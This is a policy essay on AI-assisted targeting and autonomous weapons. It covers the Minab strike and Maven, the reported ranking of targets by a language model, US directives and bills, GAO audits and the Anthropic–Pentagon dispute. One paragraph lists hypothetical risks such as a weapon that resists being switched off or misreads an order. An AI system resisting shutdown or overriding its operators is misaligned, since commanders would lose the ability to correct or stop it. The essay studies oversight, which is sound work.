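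Staff entered the site into Maven, which combines more than 150 sources of data, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing target lists took hours in earlier wars, but Maven reduced much of that work to minutes before this attack. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials said that some staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though nobody has explained why they expected this.

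Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. This is compatible with the officials' account, since the software may have worked as designed while its users believed it did something else. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it has already caught some.

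The role of any AI model in the Minab school strike is unknown. War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Maven, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first day. No public evidence shows whether Claude or any other model handled the Minab record. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, believes that a human made the decision with AI's help, according to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*, but this is his opinion and not a finding of the inquiry.

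Some details are also hard to reconcile. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. But images from early 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The images may have been older than that, or too coarse, or people may have looked at them without questioning the label. Each fault would need a different remedy, which is a good reason to publish the inquiry's report.

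If the officials' account is accurate, human approval failed mainly because the reviewers lacked information. Analysts, lawyers and commanders traditionally each review a target, but their reviews add little protection if they all start from the same wrong label. Under the protocol, attackers who are in doubt must presume that a school is not in military use, but this can't help if the information that would raise doubt is in another database. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether such a review would have caught the mistake. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

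The Minab strike is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because people approved the target and the missiles flew to the coordinates they were given. It is much stronger evidence that human approval alone does not make a weapon safe enough. Engineers could also have specified the missing safeguard exactly, as a rule that blocks any target whose label is older than the latest visible change to the site.

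### The case against autonomous weapons

Colijn and Podar argue that even rigorous testing can't make such weapons predictable, because "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". If a commander can't predict what a weapon will attack, she can't judge whether the attack will be lawful, so she shouldn't launch it.

The premise is well supported for deep networks in unfamiliar conditions. TaxiNet's errors changed sharply in the dark, and no number of daylight tests would have revealed by how much. But several of the risks that Colijn and Podar list, such as a weapon that resists being switched off, apply to systems that plan or keep learning in the field, not to an image classifier with fixed weights. Colijn and Podar's examples are also hypothetical, including one in which a system ordered to reduce the sound of gunfire attacks a fireworks display.

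Not every kind of unpredictability rules out a weapon. An artillery crew can't know who will walk into the target area while a shell is in the air, but the law permits artillery because the crew can limit where and when the shell lands. To rule out autonomous weapons altogether, critics would need to show that similar limits can't contain a network's errors. The best evidence would be trials in which weapons that had passed demanding tests attacked the wrong things far more often than predicted, even when their operators had restricted the area, the time and the type of target. Such evidence is much easier to imagine for weapons that pick out individual people in a town than for one that attacks radars at sea.

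Another objection applies whatever the error rate. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which Jensen quotes and disagrees with, holds that ethics requires human agency and intention in decisions to use force. Critics also argue that when a weapon chooses its own target, nobody may be accountable for a wrongful death. Defenders reply that the commander who sent it remains responsible, as the words "those who plan or decide upon an attack" suggest. This reply works only if the weapon is predictable enough for the commander to have foreseen roughly what it would do.

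### The case for them

Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, exhaustion, anger and confusion. A machine has none of these states, and its owners can have it hold fire until it is shot at, because losing it costs only money. Defenders of autonomous weapons conclude that a good enough machine would spare people whom a frightened soldier would shoot. Jensen argues that the law should demand the best possible application of its rules, not merely the best that humans can manage.

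The human record gives this argument some force. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. But fear is only one cause of error. The mistake at Minab came from an old label and too little checking, and a machine can repeat an old label faster than any staff officer. Lewis told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which simply copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

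Defenders would need a fair comparison, in which soldiers and machines face the same scenes with the same information, as many civilians as in the real place, and opponents trying to deceive both. If soldiers wrongly fired in one encounter out of 100 and a machine made half as many mistakes, it would take about 2,000 encounters to have a good chance of showing that the machine was any better. That is feasible in simulators and exercises, though Simmons-Edler and colleagues list gaps between exercises and combat among the known problems. The comparison should also include soldiers assisted by the machine, since armies can use both together.

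The little public data suggests the opposite, but it is old. According to War on the Rocks, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time in army evaluations as of 2024, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Today's systems may be much better, but no independent measurement shows whether the gap has closed. The analysts were not under fire, so the figures don't test the claim about frightened soldiers. They also combine all kinds of error, and a commander would need a separate figure for how often the system mistakes a civilian object for a military one.

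Even a fair comparison of error rates would leave out the number of attacks. If soldiers strike 100 targets a day and 2 percent are wrong, they make two wrongful strikes. If machines halve the error rate but raise the number of strikes to 1,000 a day, ten are wrongful. War on the Rocks reports that the opening of the Iran campaign ran at more than twice the tempo of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that, according to Project Maven, targeting has since reached 5,000 in a single day. Anyone who claims that machines will spare civilians therefore needs evidence about how armed forces will use them, as well as how accurately they identify targets.

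## How do armed forces and governments now decide what is safe enough?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets United States policy on the evidence an autonomous weapon needs. It allows such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with realistic tests, legal reviews and two rounds of approval by senior officials. American officials treat "appropriate" as a flexible term, so a weapon can comply without a person approving each shot.

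The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of reliability. Makers of autonomous weapons therefore have to find out from officials what they will accept, without a numerical target like the one catastrophic failure in a billion hours that makers of flight-control software can aim for. Some flexibility makes sense, because mistakenly firing on an empty truck does less harm than mistakenly firing on an airliner. But without a published figure, outsiders can't judge how strict the officials were.

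### What the directive requires and what engineers can show

| Requirement | What engineers can show | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Works as expected against adaptive opponents | failure rates against the countermeasures that testers tried | countermeasures that the enemy invents later |
| Stays within a set area and time, or stops or asks an operator | a proof about conventional code | whether the weapon knows its position, and who is in the area |
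| Rarely fails, and does limited harm when it does | an upper bound on the failure rate, from the 3/n rule | very low rates, and conditions nobody tested |
| Staff can audit and explain the technology | records of data and software versions, readable rules for planning | why a detector missed something |
| Engineers can reprogram it quickly | a retrained network within a short time | whether the new network kept the old one's strengths |
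| New tests and review after substantial changes | repeats of the old tests | which changes are substantial |

The limits on area and time are the easiest to meet. Conventional code can compare the weapon's position and the time with stored limits, and a weapon that can't finish its attack within them must break it off or get input from an operator. Engineers can verify that code much as they would verify a drone's braking filter.

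Tests against adaptive opponents show only how the weapon performs against the opponents who took part. The stop-sign experiments showed that a car that withstands one attack may fail against a better-designed one. A weak test team can therefore make a weapon look robust. The directive calls for "realistic and practicable countermeasures", so someone has to judge how inventive a realistic enemy would be.

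The more often an army reprograms a system, the less time it has to retest each version thoroughly. Suppose it retrains a drone's network every two weeks because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage. To confirm that the false-alarm rate is low enough for the town in the earlier example, each new version must classify about 6,000 civilian vehicles without a mistake, or about 430 a day. Testers could do that with recorded images, if the images still resemble the battlefield, but they could hardly do it with real flights.

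The directive requires a new senior review when the system's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures come to differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. The list is technically sound and covers most of the reasons why safety limits stop working, but the threshold leaves out changes that aren't judged substantial. If a front line moves through a town, the share of vehicles there that are military falls sharply, even though the software stays the same. The directive requires monitoring for changes in the surroundings, but somebody has to notice a shift like this within hours.

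Some weapons need no senior review, although they still need testing. One exemption covers weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. Another covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects, probably including systems like the Patriot. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software such as Maven at all, because Maven recommends targets but does not fire at them.

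The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report such waivers, and to report any change to the directive within 30 days.

### The revision and the Senate bill

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on the use of AI in national security. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which leaves the same question of how reliable is enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and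 Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum also revokes some Biden-era restrictions.

The U.S. Senate bill *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S.4697) would write much of the directive into law and tighten it. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 8 June, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. It would make a named commander accountable for every engagement or class of engagements, and require records detailed enough for a later review. Tests would have to include realistic civilian behaviour. The Pentagon's test office would keep a central file of incidents and unintended behaviour, which would help with the shortage of data on mistakes in war.

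The bill would also narrow the exemption for supervised defensive weapons. Such a weapon would need the full review if its engagement zone covered a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure. Officials would have to certify that the weapon can tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects in cluttered surroundings.

Under its most restrictive technical rule, an unmanned weapon that lost its communications link could not choose and attack a new target, though it could continue towards one that a person had already selected. Engineers could specify and verify this rule precisely. It would also forbid one of the most valuable military uses of autonomy, which is choosing and attacking new targets after an enemy jams the link. Jamming is an obvious defence against remotely controlled drones.

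By contrast, the bill is weak on human review. Tests "may include" whether operators have enough time to think and can reject a recommendation, but the bill doesn't require this. It also leaves a gap around AI that recommends targets, which it mentions only in systems that already count as autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether Maven would qualify.

The definitions of autonomous weapons are also unsettled. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that they need an update. The directive's definition covers weapons that can "select and engage" targets by themselves, while the bill's covers those that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Read literally, the bill's "or" means that its definition would include a weapon that finds targets by itself but waits for a person to fire, even though the bill elsewhere treats such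 a weapon as semi-autonomous.

### The push for speed

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. It allows officials to waive test rules and calls for the department to field new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, within 30 days. That month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

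Thirty days is long enough to collect some kinds of evidence. By the 3/n rule, showing that a model makes fewer than one error in 1,000 tasks takes 3,000 error-free tasks, or 100 a day for a month. A computer can run that many if it can also mark the answers, but the count starts again with each new model. It probably takes longer to find out whether staff come to trust the model too much, as officials said some did before the Minab strike.

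The Pentagon has also asked to raise funding for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes the command as a response to a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology.

Planners want the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 and expect to choose a commander by 7 January, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new command of this kind needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers without new legislation. The milestones Vincent lists concern guidance to the forces, careers in robotics, purchasing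 powers and the choice of commander. None concerns testing, though the command could still use the existing test system.

Military doctrine is moving in the same direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes targeting guidance, reviewed by Bloomberg, that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The guidance foresees a move from people initiating actions to AI initiating them "with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The reply and the guidance can both be accurate, since the official was describing present practice rather than the future.

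### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published two reviews in 2026 that bear on whether the Pentagon follows its own rules. For the October review, it surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 projects that use AI. The ten included systems that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. GAO compared the officials' answers with six "responsible AI" tenets that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo.

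Six officials reported that their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continue to monitor the system in service. Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

The six reports of risk are the least worrying of these results, because a team that has found no risks may not have looked. The three uncertain answers are more serious, since nobody can detect a change in surroundings without monitoring. Some projects were at an early stage, however, and their teams might still have made plans. In an NPR report published by KJZZ, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding rules. The directive, by contrast, requires a monitoring plan before autonomous weapons that need senior review are fielded.

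GAO's sample of ten projects is too small to show how common these problems are, and ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes the projects as selected cases. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The survey also relied on officials' descriptions of their own projects and included no tests of the systems.

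Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports GAO evidence on staffing that does not depend on the sample: the division responsible for the tenets had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February. By April, 29 of the 64 steps in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more cooperation could have eased problems they ran into during that gap.

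The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the review appeared. Officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation.

The June review, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), covers the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic tests of American weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, this office develops test standards for autonomous weapons, judges whether the weapons it oversees meet them, and directs how data is collected after fielding. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff and drop any work the law did not require. It had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list that year.

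The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The end of work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but concluded that the office could no longer oversee weapons as broadly and deeply as before.

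GAO based these findings on staffing data, documents and interviews. Staff whose colleagues have lost their jobs have a reason to emphasise the damage, and GAO did not identify any faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts. The review also covers weapons of every kind, not just autonomous ones. But the autonomous weapons that the Pentagon wants to buy in large numbers are harder to test than most, and the office now has fewer people to check the results.

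### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies a model can also try to decide which uses are safe enough. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the dispute that followed when Anthropic tried. The company wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth said Anthropic must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful.

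Trump then tried to bar the whole federal government from using Anthropic's model Claude. Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging national security systems. Anthropic sued, but by 1 October, according to C4ISRNET, a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company.

NSPM-11 turned the government's position into general policy. Mondaq reports that the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies. It also calls for contract terms that stop any company from blocking, disabling or materially changing an AI system on which national security relies.

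The Pentagon's strongest argument is that authority over a system's use should rest with commanders, because they answer to an elected government and suppliers don't. Commanders also need to know that a system will still work if a battle develops in a way its maker dislikes. Anthropic's strongest argument is that a contract can remain in force when policy changes. The Pentagon can revise its directive or waive the review, so a company that wants a firm limit has reason to write one into the contract.

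Neither position measures how reliable a model is. The law may permit a use for which nobody has tested the model, and a supplier's refusal is not evidence of how often its model would pick the wrong target. To measure reliability, the two sides would need to specify a task, such as telling military trucks from civilian ones in a particular region, and test the model against an active opponent. A ban on use could then end when the evidence met an agreed standard, unless the ban rested on an ethical objection to machines choosing whom to kill.

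### When delay costs lives

Waiting for better evidence can also kill people. If an enemy's drones attack a base every week, each month of testing is another month without a defence. Test results also go out of date quickly, and a year-long trial may give precise results against jammers that the enemy no longer uses. Early use reveals faults that test planners didn't anticipate.

Hegseth applied this reasoning to counter-drone weapons in September. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials will grant interim or conditional approvals when tests show low or manageable risk. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the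 necessary information.

A hypothetical example shows when it makes sense to field a weapon before testing it thoroughly. Suppose an automatic gun would save one life a month at a base, and thorough testing would take six more months. Waiting would lose six lives. But the gun may have a hidden fault that the tests would find and that would otherwise kill 20 people before anyone corrected it. If the chance of a fault is 10 percent, fielding the gun now would cause two deaths on average, so the base should have it at once; at 50 percent the average rises to ten, so the base should wait. The two options break even at 30 percent.

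Officials can estimate p only from testing and experience, so a smaller test office makes the calculation less trustworthy. But they can reduce the harm a fault would do. If they first allow the gun only at a remote base where it could kill at most four bystanders, early use leads to fewer deaths than waiting, whatever p is. This kind of conditional approval resembles Waymo's expansion one city at a time. This approach stops being worthwhile if commanders then treat the results from the remote base as clearance to use the gun at a base beside a town.

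The argument that early use reveals faults also depends on someone recognising and reporting them. Soldiers will quickly notice a gun that fails to fire, but they may never learn that a drone destroyed a farmer's truck.

The Pentagon could buy weapons faster by adopting the testing practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly, according to an earlier GAO review described in MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. Those companies involve testers from the start, test in short cycles and use detailed digital models. GAO compared their practices with Pentagon policy and made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Short cycles are good at finding common faults while they are still easy to fix, but putting a bound on rare faults still takes thousands of trials.

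### Other states and the talks in Geneva

Britain has given the task to Responsible AI Senior Officers. Their report, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), covers progress since 2024 in turning policy into practice. It is the ministry's account of its own work, whereas the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports to Congress from outside the Pentagon. In Ukraine, where delay does more immediate harm, a former defence minister has launched the "Army of Robots" initiative, according to C4ISRNET.

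Governments have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty with 128 parties. A group of government experts has a three-year mandate, ending in 2026, to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus. Its draft describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks.

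The group's session of 2 to 6 March 2026 produced revised wording but no agreement on binding rules. Campaign groups and observers counted more than 70 states in favour of starting negotiations based on the draft. Before the session began, Russia and the United States had opposed any new binding instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted the text to explain how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and to add measures for their particular risks, rather than only restate that law.

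Delegates also disagreed about the human role. The American delegation opposed the phrase "human control" and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead, which other delegations considered too weak. Engineers can test whether an operator is able to stop an attack in time, but no test of the weapon can show whether its commander acted in good faith. After the March session, one meeting remained under the mandate. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text.
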